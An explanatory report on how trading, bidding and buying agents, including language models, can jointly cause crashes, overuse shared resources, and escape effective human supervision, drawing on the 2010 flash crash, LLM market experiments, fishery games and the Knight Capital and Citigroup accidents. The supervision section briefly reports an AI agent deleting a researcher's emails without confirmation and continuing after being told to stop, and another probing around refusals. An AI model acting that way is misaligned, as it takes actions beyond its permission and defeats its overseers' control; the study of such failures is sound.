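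High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then began selling at 2:41 and sold around 2,000 of them. Much of their trading was with one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

This passing around of contracts sped up the selling program, which was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Suppose investors trade 50,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves and volume doubles to 100,000, the program sells 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared. The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. A similar sale earlier in the year had taken more than five hours,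 but this one took about 20 minutes.

Between 2:41 and 2:45, the E-mini fell by more than 5%. Standing offers to buy it dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

A second crisis occurred in individual shares. Many market makers' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply, and staff had to decide whether to resume. Some firms withdrew altogether, and some of the remaining orders were filled at prices nobody had meant to trade at. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their recent values, some at a penny or less. According to Ross and colleagues, the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value. By 3 p.m., most prices had returned to sensible levels.

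Each firm that paused its program was being careful with its own money, and its supervisors were doing their job. Together, the pauses removed the buyers the market needed. Real supervision would therefore not have been enough to prevent this part of the crash, because stopping an agent can also harm people outside the firm.

People still disagree about who was responsible. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the mutual fund company's sale was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of trading at the time. The program sold more than half of its contracts after the low point, while the price was recovering. That makes it difficult to blame the crash on the size of the order alone.

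*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. An earlier draft concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made volatility worse. The two findings are compatible. Programs that hold few contracts and sell them quickly are harmless on a normal day, but even many of them together can't absorb a large sale, and they add to the selling when they reach their limits.

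Manipulation may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with using a program to place large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. The CFTC held that his orders had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. But he had switched off the program shortly before the steepest fall, so he probably wasn't the main cause.

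The trading programs in the 2010 crash mostly followed fixed rules, so the crash is evidence about automation in general, not about learning or language models. It shows that agents can do serious damage together without learning to collude and without any of them malfunctioning. Accidents such as Knight Capital's in 2012 and Citigroup's in 2022 are different because each began with an error inside one firm.

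### Evidence that language models trade more calmly

Several experiments suggest that language models would make markets steadier. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, repeats with language models an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. It tests for herding, in which investors ignore their own information and copy others. Suppose everyone has a private hint about whether a share is good, all hints are equally reliable, and the first two investors buy. A third investor with a bad hint may reason that two good hints outweigh one bad one, and buy as well. The fourth faces the same reasoning, and the result is what economists call an information cascade, in which purchases reveal nothing about the buyers' hints.

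Hansen and Lee gave similar instructions to four language models and averaged the results. The models acted on their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their own information, they tended to trade against the crowd.

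The models relied too much on private information, since other people's trades can be informative. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models did join cascades where this was the best choice, though they still tended to avoid following the crowd. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so trades that are best for each firm could still make the market as a whole more volatile.

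The models were also less logical than they appear from these percentages. The private hints were colours, and the results were much the same when green meant the asset was likely to be valuable and red meant it was not. When the researchers swapped the two, the models made very few rational decisions. They had evidently learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing, and many models could make the same mistake at the same time.

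*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a different experiment, which is known for producing bubbles among human traders. Traders buy and sell an asset that pays 0.4 or 1 in each period, with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. The average payment is 0.7, so the asset is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout. Each language-model market had 20 copies of one model, each instructed to maximise its own profit. The table gives the typical distance between the market price and 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

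| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average of 19 markets) | 20.7 |

Even the worst model stayed far closer to the right price than people did. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced a small bubble and a crash, and with GPT-3.5 the price rose steadily without crashing. When Henning and colleagues mixed all six models in one market, the price stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and a bubble formed in the third. All of these models are old, and the most accurate ones did best, which gives some reason to expect newer models to do well in this test.

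### Runs on a simulated fund

A decision is harder when the right choice depends on what others will do than when it depends on a price anyone can calculate. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied this harder kind of decision in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, using a simulated mutual fund whose investors can withdraw their money before its investments mature.

Suppose ten investors have put £100 each into a fund, and every £1 of its assets will be worth £1.20 at maturity. An investor who leaves early gets £100 back, but the fund must sell £125 of assets to raise it, because quick sales fetch only 80p in the pound. If one investor leaves, the other nine end up with about £117 each. If five leave, the rest get only £90 each. An investor therefore does better to stay if fewer than four others leave, and to leave if more than four do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving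 are both stable outcomes, but if everyone leaves, the investors together lose money on assets that would have made a profit at maturity.

Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning programs with language models in a game of this kind. Both behaved as theory predicts when the fund's prospects were very good or very bad. When prospects were in between and either outcome was possible, the Q-learning programs all left below the same cut-off and stayed above it. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed.

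The difference grew when the fund had a chance of default but the same average return. An investor who cares only about average returns should ignore that change, and the language models, which worked out the expected value, mostly did. Q-learning programs left far too often, because an occasional default taught them to avoid staying. Dou and colleagues called this bias "artificial stupidity". In their trading market it kept the programs' profits high, but here it causes unnecessary runs on the fund.

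The language models became more consistent when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, because these private signals helped them form similar expectations about one another. They settled close to the cut-off that theory predicts, while the Q-learning programs kept withdrawing more than they should.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the information the agents received. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, and an agent that trusts its hint and ignores the crowd will not herd. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary, so agents that trust what they read will all make the same mistake without copying each other. A low rate of herding is therefore no evidence that agents will behave differently from one another.

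The experiments agree more than their titles suggest. Language models traded well when they had reliable information about value, both in Henning and colleagues' market and in Ross and colleagues' market without the false comments. They did badly when the shared information was false, and they became unpredictable when the value of a choice depended on other agents' choices. Such agents might well produce fewer ordinary bubbles than people do, but larger joint errors on the rare occasions when they are all misled.

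The instruction to maximise profit seems to matter less than one might expect. Henning and colleagues also told their agents to maximise profit, and most markets stayed calm. Hansen and Lee gave their agents more detailed guidance on the best decision, but those agents joined cascades. A supervisor who reads only an agent's stated goal would learn little about how it will behave in a crisis.

None of these experiments had fast, continuous trading like that of the 2010 flash crash, with borrowed money and market makers who can stop trading. They show more about how an agent makes a single decision than about what happens in the seconds that follow, so they are weak evidence against feedback loops, which can arise even when each decision is sensible.

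### What central banks are testing

Central banks have begun their own experiments. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, will work with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated financial market. Some asset managers in it will follow fixed rules and others will use language models. The project aims to show how the language models interpret information and allocate money, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

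Logos concerns how managers allocate portfolios, so it should help establish how alike language-model agents are, but it may be less useful for understanding crashes that happen within minutes. The Bank of England is also working with foreign counterparts to test for herding among trading agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

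In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or make volatility worse (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This warning was about what agents could do and is not evidence that they have done it.

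Nobody has yet traced a market crash to language-model agents, likely in part because few large institutions let them trade alone. But use by individual investors is growing. Wang and Saxena report that the American broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for trading through AI agents by September 2026. This count does not measure how much money the accounts control or how many of them use the same model.

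The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because no public record shows which model was behind an order. Even in 2010, when trading programs were simpler, regulators took nearly five months to publish their account of a crash that lasted minutes, and authorities took nearly five years to charge Sarao.

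## Overuse of shared resources by buying and bidding agents

Trading agents affect other people through prices, whereas the booking-site agent described earlier harmed other users by slowing the site down. A single agent caused that slowdown, but the problem is usually worse when many deployers' agents use the same resource.

A common-pool resource is shared by many users, and each user's consumption leaves less for the rest. Some of these resources can be depleted. Catching fish this year, for example, leaves fewer to breed. Others only become congested, like a website that slows when it has too many visitors and recovers once they leave. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) credits H. Scott Gordon with showing in 1954 that when anyone may fish, competition destroys the surplus the fishery could have produced.

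### How profitable use can leave no surplus

Suppose n agents use a shared service and together get £(12n − n²) of value from it each day. Shared equally, that is £(12 − n) per agent. Each agent costs its deployer £2 a day to run.

| Agents | Value to each | Total value | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £11 | £11 | £2 | £9 |
| 5 | £7 | £35 | £10 | £25 |
| 6 | £6 | £36 | £12 | £24 |
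| 10 | £2 | £20 | £20 | £0 |

Suppose each of n agents earns £(12 − n) a day and costs its deployer £2 a day. Deployers keep adding agents until there are ten, when the total surplus, £(10n − n²) a day, has fallen to zero. The surplus is highest with five agents. A sixth earns its deployer £4 a day after costs but reduces the earnings of each of the other five by £1 a day, so the group as a whole is £1 a day worse off.

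A charge of £5 per agent raises the cost of taking part to £7, so only five agents enter. The whole surplus of £25 goes to whoever collects the charge, leaving deployers no better off than they were with ten agents. A single firm that owned all the agents would also stop at five, because it would take into account the losses each extra agent caused its others.

Under free entry, lower running costs do not change the surplus. If the running cost fell to £1, agents would keep entering until there were 11, and the surplus would still be zero. This is a reason to expect more overuse of shared resources as agents become cheaper to run.

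Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can avoid overusing shared resources through monitoring, graduated penalties and rules of their own, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount. These methods are harder to apply when the users are anonymous programs whose owners have never met.

The electricity that data centres use to run agents is a separate externality. It depends on how much computing an agent does, and an agent that does little computing can still overuse shared resources through its requests or purchases, for example by buying a shop's entire stock.

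There is less evidence on overuse than on pricing and trading. Blockchains and stock exchanges keep records detailed enough to measure overuse, but the figures for websites are incomplete and those for ticket bots are worse. Hardly any of the measured cases involve language models.

### Bots on blockchains

The closest real match to the worked example comes from blockchains, shared ledgers that record transactions in blocks of limited size. Users pay fees for "gas", a measure of the computing work a transaction requires. If a token has different prices on two exchanges that run on the same blockchain, a bot can profit by buying on one and selling on the other.

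On older networks, bots look for a price gap first and then send a transaction to exploit it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these strategies, explains that many newer networks don't show pending transactions to the public. Bots there send a constant stream of speculative transactions, each of which trades only if it finds a price gap.

*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that bots' attempts to trade used over half of all gas on the Base and Optimism networks in early 2025. Only 6% to 12% of the attempts led to a trade, and the bots paid less than a quarter of total fees.

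In this model, anyone can run a bot, so bots keep entering until the average attempt makes no profit. Suppose the price gaps in one block are worth $100 in total. If an attempt costs $1, bots will make about 100 attempts, and if it costs $4, about 25. They spend roughly $100 either way, but with the higher fee the network has a quarter as many attempts to process. The fees are a transfer to whoever runs the network, so the waste consists of the computing work and the block space that other users lose.

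Base's history broadly fits the model. After an upgrade in March 2024 made transactions much cheaper, Base raised its capacity in steps. By June 2025, the bots' gas use had grown 184-fold and everyone else's about 11-fold. Base introduced a minimum gas price in December 2025 and then raised it four times. The bots' share of gas fell from 27% to around 10% by the end of February 2026 and was mostly below 10% from March to June.

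Despite the overall fall, bot activity rose after two of the five steps, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities. On Arbitrum, another network, the share fell only from 22% to 20% after the minimum price doubled. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the effect.

In the model, bots raise gas prices for everyone and drive out some users when block space is scarce. When there is spare space, the burden falls on the computers that process the transactions. Several blockchain indexing services, including Etherscan, announced an end to free access to Base records, citing the cost of handling so many transactions. *When Priority Fails* (2025), which examined failed transactions on five networks, found that bots there rarely paid extra for priority and competed more on speed than on bids.

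### The speed race on stock exchanges

When a share's price moves on one exchange, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders rush to accept those offers while the market makers who posted them rush to cancel. The fastest wins, but speed doesn't make the prize larger. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, trading firms have paid for early access to price data and put their computers in the exchange's data centre. Each firm's spending reduces its rivals' chance of winning, much as each extra agent in the worked example reduces what the others get.

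Ordinary trading data show only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, which also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. It reports about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume.

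The average race was worth only about half of the smallest permitted price step. But market makers recover their losses by widening the gap between their buy and sell prices, so ordinary investors pay too. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. Market designs that ended the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%.

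"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races between high-speed traders put about $5 billion a year at stake in share markets worldwide. The loss to society is smaller, because much of that money moves from one trader to another and only the resources spent on being faster are wasted. With free entry, firms would spend the entire prize on speed, but six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses, so the leaders may well keep some of the money as profit.

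### Crawlers and shopping agents on websites

Websites can deliver popular pages cheaply from a cache of ready-made copies, but requests for obscure pages have to go to the main servers, which costs more. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, showing that AI bots account for about 35% of page views but over 65% of the most expensive requests. On those figures, a bot's page view is roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. The paper also cites a controlled test in which the share of requests that the cache could not serve doubled once AI traffic reached a quarter of the total.

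*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions crawlers that competed to download training data and accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to avoid certain pages, but compliance is voluntary. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots were less likely to obey stricter requests, such as a ban on certain pages. A deployer whose bot complies gets less data, and the site may be just as slow because of other deployers' bots.

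AI bot traffic is growing quickly. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reported that AI bot visits rose by over 60% in a year, based on data from 51Degrees. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that AI agent traffic rose by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The second figure comes from DataDome, which sells protection against bots and so has an interest in reporting large numbers.

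Neither figure measures harm, and many of these bots collect text without buying or selling anything. A shopping agent that checks 200 shops for one pair of shoes would put the same kind of load on their servers, but no comparable estimate exists for shopping agents alone.

### Tickets, appointments and scarce stock

Suppose a band sells 1,000 tickets at £50 each when people would pay £120. A bot's owner can make £70 on each ticket by reselling it, or £70,000 on all of them. Fans who would have got a ticket for £50 are worse off, but most of what they lose goes to the reseller. *Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory* (2023) argues that scalping is not necessarily an externality, since resale helps match a limited supply with demand.

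The race to buy the tickets imposes a clearer external cost. Competing resellers might together spend close to £70,000 on bots, fake accounts and ways around purchase limits, which creates no extra seats. The bots' requests also slow down the site for everyone else. The same applies to limited-edition trainers or a scarce games console.

Reselling driving test or visa appointments is harder to defend. An office that gives out free slots in order of application does not intend them to go to the highest bidder, and the people who need a slot most may be unable to pay.

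In 2016 the United States banned using bots to get around limits on ticket purchases, so the practice was evidently common enough to trouble legislators. But good estimates of how much it harms outsiders are lacking, as is evidence that newer AI agents have made it worse.

### Procurement agents and the bullwhip effect

Buying agents can also cause problems by over-ordering. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in what customers buy cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a distributor each aim to hold two weeks' stock, based on the latest week's sales, and deliveries arrive immediately. Customers who had been buying 100 units a week then start buying 110.

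| | Before | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 370 | 0 |

In the first week, the shop orders 110 units to replace what it sold and 20 more to raise its stock from 200 to 220. The wholesaler treats the order for 130 as its new level of sales and orders 190. The distributor does the same with that order and orders 370 from the factory. A week later, the wholesaler and distributor have far too much stock, so the factory gets no order. Customers' purchases rose by only 10% and each buyer followed a sensible rule, but the factory may have to pay for overtime and then for idle machines.

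In a shortage, over-ordering becomes a common-pool problem. Suppose two manufacturers each need 100 chips, but the supplier has only 150 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and the other gets 50. If both order 200, each gets 75 again, and the supplier is misled about how many chips its customers need.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of this effect. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. The researchers ran each model 30 times over 25 simulated weeks and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students.

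The newer models beat the students. Without special help, GPT-5 mini cut total costs by 33% and the small open model Qwen-3 4B cut them by 77%. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'.

Some runs went much worse than the average. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644, even though customer demand was the same in every run. In repeated runs of Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little, while the distributor's and the factory's varied a lot, and the differences grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, which suggests that the problem is how the model plans its orders, not random variation between answers.

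A spending cap reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. A firm could impose such a cap without anyone reviewing individual orders.

Players in the Beer Game all aim to keep the whole chain's costs down, so the bad runs result from poor coordination rather than selfishness. Agents working for separate firms would have less reason to limit their suppliers' costs. The experiment shows that buying agents can incur lower average costs than people and still pass on large, unpredictable swings to suppliers.

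### Fast replies in a simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation from Microsoft, up to 100 customers each have an agent that looks for a supplier among as many as 300 businesses, also represented by agents. A customer might want a particular dish at the lowest price from a restaurant with parking. Some models came close to the best possible result when the customers' agents received the three best matches, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves.

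Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were available. This is some evidence against the fear that agents will search exhaustively and flood every seller with questions, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did message every business it found. Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

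The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time and third offers hardly ever won, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. If real shopping agents behaved like this, sellers would have good reason to spend money on replying faster, as trading firms do in the speed race, instead of improving what they sell. The study did not include such spending, and all the AI models it tested are now old.

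### Fishing games for language models

A game is the easiest way to study whether agents will hold back to preserve a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then all of them see the catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. Two other versions, about a pasture and a river, use the same arithmetic.

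In a 2024 test of 15 models, GPT-4o did best, keeping a shared resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 47% and GPT-4 7%, while most models never succeeded. After four GPT-4o agents had settled into a routine, the researchers added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, and the resource's survival rate fell to 33%.

Newer models do better when there are enough fish for every agent. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them in a version of the fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive. The lake lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and in 52.5% of runs it lasted and no agent starved. The second figure rose to 75% when agents could write and vote on rules, though that improvement may be due to chance. When the lake gradually shrank, at most 5% of runs ended without starvation,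 with or without rules.

Shared resources also seem to last longer when agents have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar four-agent game and reported detailed results for six models. When the agents had equal power, the pool survived every run for five of the models, including GPT-5, and the average survival rate across all six was 90%. That average fell to 47% when one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, and to 23% when that agent could also take everything that was left.

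The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because agents in the game give up little by showing restraint. An agent that takes another $3 from the pool gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its equal share of what remains, for a net gain of only 25 cents. Users of real shared resources rarely get such a direct financial return for leaving them alone.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues removed the conversation and told four copies of a model to maintain their own electricity supply by drawing on a shared reserve. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 preserved the reserve as long as their needs did not exceed its maximum replenishment rate. When needs were 10% or 20% above that rate, all three ran the reserve down and later had less electricity themselves. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved it if they gave enough weight to the future.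 The agents therefore failed at their own goal, which makes this an example of short-sightedness more than of rational greed.

A different learning rule can prevent the collapse. *Kant-Q* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning based on the idea that everyone will act alike. Five programs using it kept the GovSim fishery going for the full 12 months at 10 tons each. But a profit-seeking deployer would have little reason to choose this rule if its rivals' agents took more.

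These games have four or five players, whereas a popular website may have thousands of agents using it at once. Willis and colleagues simulated larger groups, using strategies that three models had written as code, some selfish and some meant to benefit the group. The simulated users picked a model and a general attitude, let the program run without approving its actions, and tended to copy users who earned more. In a common-pool game with groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded strategies, and the group scored 91% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best. With groups of 64, only 19% of users did, and the score was 15%. Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of cooperative users, who did well and were then copied by others, but large groups hardly ever did. The simulation ran for 2,000 rounds of copying, so it indicates where imitation might lead but not how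 soon.

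## Nominal supervision and why supervisors do not intervene

Any of the agents described so far could have a supervisor and still do the same harm. Supervision is effective only if five conditions hold:

1. The supervisor sees the relevant facts.
2. The supervisor understands them.
3. There is time to act before the harm is done.
4. The supervisor has the authority to stop the agent, and the agent actually stops.
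5. The supervisor has a reason to stop it.

Supervision is nominal if any of these five conditions is missing. Even if each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 59% of the time.

A supervisor's authority over an agent has to include a control that works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

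### Which conditions fail for each harm

When prices are high, supervisors usually fail to intervene because they don't see the problem or don't understand it. In the two-shop market, a manager whose agent has settled at £8 sees a daily profit of £36 and no complaints. No report shows that the shop would earn £32 at the competitive benchmark. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. Here, a price of £8 looks the same whether it comes from strong demand or from two programs that have stopped undercutting each other.

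In a crash, supervisors mainly lack time. The steepest part of the 2010 flash crash lasted about four minutes, so a supervisor who took five minutes to find out what was happening would have acted after the low point. Supervisors also see only their own firm's orders, so those who paused their programs that day could not know how many others were doing the same.

Even a supervisor with full control of one agent cannot prevent overuse of a shared resource. In the earlier example, ten agents share a service and each earns £2 a day, exactly what each costs to run. If one supervisor withdrew an agent, the remaining nine would earn £3 each, and the £1 profit would soon attract a replacement. On a website with thousands of users, one agent's share of the slowdown would also be too small to notice.

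### A supervisor who works for the firm

Suppose the manager of one shop has all the facts, including that the benchmark is £6, and could bring both shops back to it by cutting the price first. Each shop would then earn £4 a day less. Each shop's customers would gain about £14 a day, because they would save £2 on each of the six units they already buy and gain about £2 more from buying two extra units. In total, the two shops would lose £8 a day and their customers would gain about £28.

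The manager would still have no reason to intervene, because the employer profits from the high price. Supervision can therefore work well for the deployer while remaining nominal for everyone else. Better screens, more training and a faster off switch would help with errors that cost the firm money, but they would not remove an external cost that the firm profits from.

Well-documented trading accidents at Knight Capital and Citigroup show how supervision can fail even when the firm has strong reasons to want it to work. Neither accident involved a learning agent. Knight Capital's software followed fixed code, and Citigroup's error began when a person typed a number in the wrong place.

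### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its accident is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012, Knight was updating its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, but did not retest the function. During the 2012 update, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

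On 1 August, the day the new code was to go into use, an internal system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30. The emails named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

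Senior staff saw the position growing as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen displayed no limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

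Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. Its staff clearly met only one of the conditions for intervening, which was having a reason to act. They had plenty of data but little usable information, did not understand the fault, and had almost no time. The SEC also found that technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so their authority was unclear in practice.

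Knight bore most of the cost. Its losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* recounts that a group of investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a competitor, Getco. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some outside traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, so much of the effect on them was a transfer and not a loss to society.

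### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the entry created a set of orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size. One field on the screen normally multiplied the units by the index price, but a data feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore read −58 million, which looked right. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

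A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which nobody on the desk could override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all at once without reading to the end. A final box showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. An algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces, at a pace meant to take all day.

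| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

Fourteen minutes after the pop-up, the trader noticed a strange position on another screen, found the mistake and cancelled the orders. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close.

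Two teams should have caught the error sooner. The one that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff there saw the market falling, so they called other desks and checked news services to find out why. The other team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the parallel notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

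The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also helps explain the careless click. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader indicated that such pop-ups appeared frequently. In August 2020, Citigroup's auditors had found that managers did not monitor overrides of soft warnings in the same order system. A hard limit on the total value of a set of orders would have stopped the whole sale, and Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013.

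Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. Germany's financial regulator fined the group's German unit €12.975 million (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). That unit had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades*, 2024). Investors who sold during the dip also lost money to those who bought.

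At the final dialog box, the trader seemed to meet every condition for intervening. The screen showed the correct total, which was absurd for that desk, and the trader had time to read it and could have cancelled everything with one click. But the trader was not paying attention, and without attention a supervisor can neither take in the facts nor understand them. The people assigned to monitor the orders did not stop any of them. Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%.

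### Why people approve without reading

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking it. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that both experts and beginners are prone to it, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran the largest recent experiment on approving agents' actions. As *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one harmless permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50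 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was making that checker the default. The testers were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Those low stakes do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout.

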